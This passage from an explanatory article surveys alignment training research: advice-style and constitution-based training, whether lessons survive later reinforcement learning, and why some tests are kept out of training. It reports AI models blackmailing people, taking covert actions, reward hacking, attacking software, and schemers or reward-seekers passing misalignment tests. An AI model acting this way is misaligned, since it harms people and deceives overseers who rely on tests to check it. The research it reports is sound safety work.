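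Conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faces the dilemma and asks for advice worked better still. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of them lowered the rate to about 1%, while the examples that resembled the test needed about 85 million tokens to do the same. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that final rewriting, the rate was 19%.

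Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one comparison. According to Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of runs. Haiku 4.5's score means less because Anthropic trained it on scenarios much like the test. By May 2026, Anthropic had used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, but in July Mythos 5 attacked strangers' software.

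Whether such lessons last seems to depend on what later training rewards. Kutasov and colleagues prepared versions of a small Claude model in different ways, then trained each with reinforcement learning. The versions that began better aligned than the others remained so. But this reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it rewarded much the same conduct that the documents described. Jose and Stastny's training rewarded hacking, and their documents failed. Researchers at OpenAI, whose work Jose and Stastny cite, found that the effects of a similar early stage often didn't survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking from tasks that encourage it.

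Teaching a model the reasons for good conduct seems more likely to change what it aims for than better graders or inoculation. The advice conversations never rewarded the model for resisting temptations, but it resisted more of them afterwards, as we'd expect if it had come to care about the reasons. However, a model that seeks reward could behave the same way, because a detailed account of what Anthropic wants would also help it predict what Anthropic's graders will reward. Some of the good conduct may instead be specific to a character the model plays. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, and even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether graders reward the constitution's values,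 both before and after this training.

### Alignment training before or after capability training

If alignment training comes first, the model starts capability training with a motive to follow intent, when it has had less practice at working out what graders want. Rewards that agree with intent could then strengthen that motive, but flawed rewards will work against it for the rest of training.

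The study of covert actions tested how well the training on principles lasted in one model by following it with coding practice that used more than 100 times as much computation. The rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the rate of about 9% before the training on principles. The model cited the principles in 65.8% of cases, down from 81.5%, and more often reasoned that finishing the task mattered more than avoiding a covert action. The effect lasted fairly well for a small amount of training, but a company's full programme of reinforcement learning would put the model under much more pressure.

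Doing alignment training last avoids that wear. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists this as a way to make training favour the intended motives, by using high-quality examples of aligned behaviour to try to overwrite whatever the model has learned. This selects for good behaviour in the situations the examples cover, but misconduct can remain in others. After MacDiarmid and colleagues' models had learned to hack, chat-based safety training removed their misconduct from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models worked as agents. Dubiński and colleagues found a milder version of this in GPT-4o, which they trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. The second stage almost eliminated misaligned answers, but a prompt that asked for answers as Python code still produced them 0.41% of the time, about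 ten times as often as without that request.

By the time late training begins, the model may also already be a reward-seeker, which can treat alignment training as one more task to score well on. The speaker on covert actions expects a highly test-aware model to reason about which answer the training rewards, and expects reward to strengthen that reasoning, making the model "basically a reward hacker for alignment". Late training is therefore riskier for changing a model's goals, though it may be better for correcting particular behaviour. Developers can combine early and late training, and in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments the benefits of earlier training on documents, training on good examples and later reinforcement learning added up.

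### Keeping some tests out of training

Developers need a way to check whether the training worked, and they can easily lose it by training on scenarios that resemble the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built like the blackmail test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved in less familiar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 did. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on test-like scenarios improved results on the test but not on a broader assessment kept out of training. They warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

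The alternative is to use a test only to choose between finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* describes a hypothetical developer whose training ideas produce a misaligned model 90% of the time, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass. If 10% of misaligned models also pass, then 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of 100 would pass, so choosing a model that passes raises the chance of getting an aligned one from 10% to 50%. If the developer instead trains every model until it passes, all 100 pass and the chance stays at 10%.

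The essay compares this to finding a French speaker by offering money to the first passer-by who can translate a phrase. The offer works if it takes people by surprise. If a poster announces the phrase in advance, anyone can look up the translation, and the winner is no more likely to speak French than any other passer-by.

The benefit is small if aligned models are rare or the test is weak. With 1% of models aligned, and aligned models only twice as likely to pass, selection raises the chance to just 2%. It also depends on which misaligned models pass. Suppose that 10 of the 100 models are schemers, which behave well on the test as often as intent-followers do, and that the developer adds a second test as good as the first and independent of it:

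| Model | Trained | Pass one test | Pass both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-follower | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Reward-seeker | 80 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Schemer | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |

The second test removes nearly all the remaining reward-seekers, but the developer is still as likely to pick a schemer as an intent-follower, and more tests of the same kind would not change that.

Selection doesn't change any model's aim, but it could lead developers to a training method that produces intent-followers if they use the results to discard methods rather than to adjust one method until its models pass. They then need another training run after each failure, and with the first set of figures they would need between five and six runs on average to get one model that passes. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, argues that developers can't keep every useful signal out of training,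 because almost anything they train on has some connection with alignment. Some signals are more useful for training and others for checking the model, and how developers divide them affects how well they can measure alignment and how much they spend on retraining.
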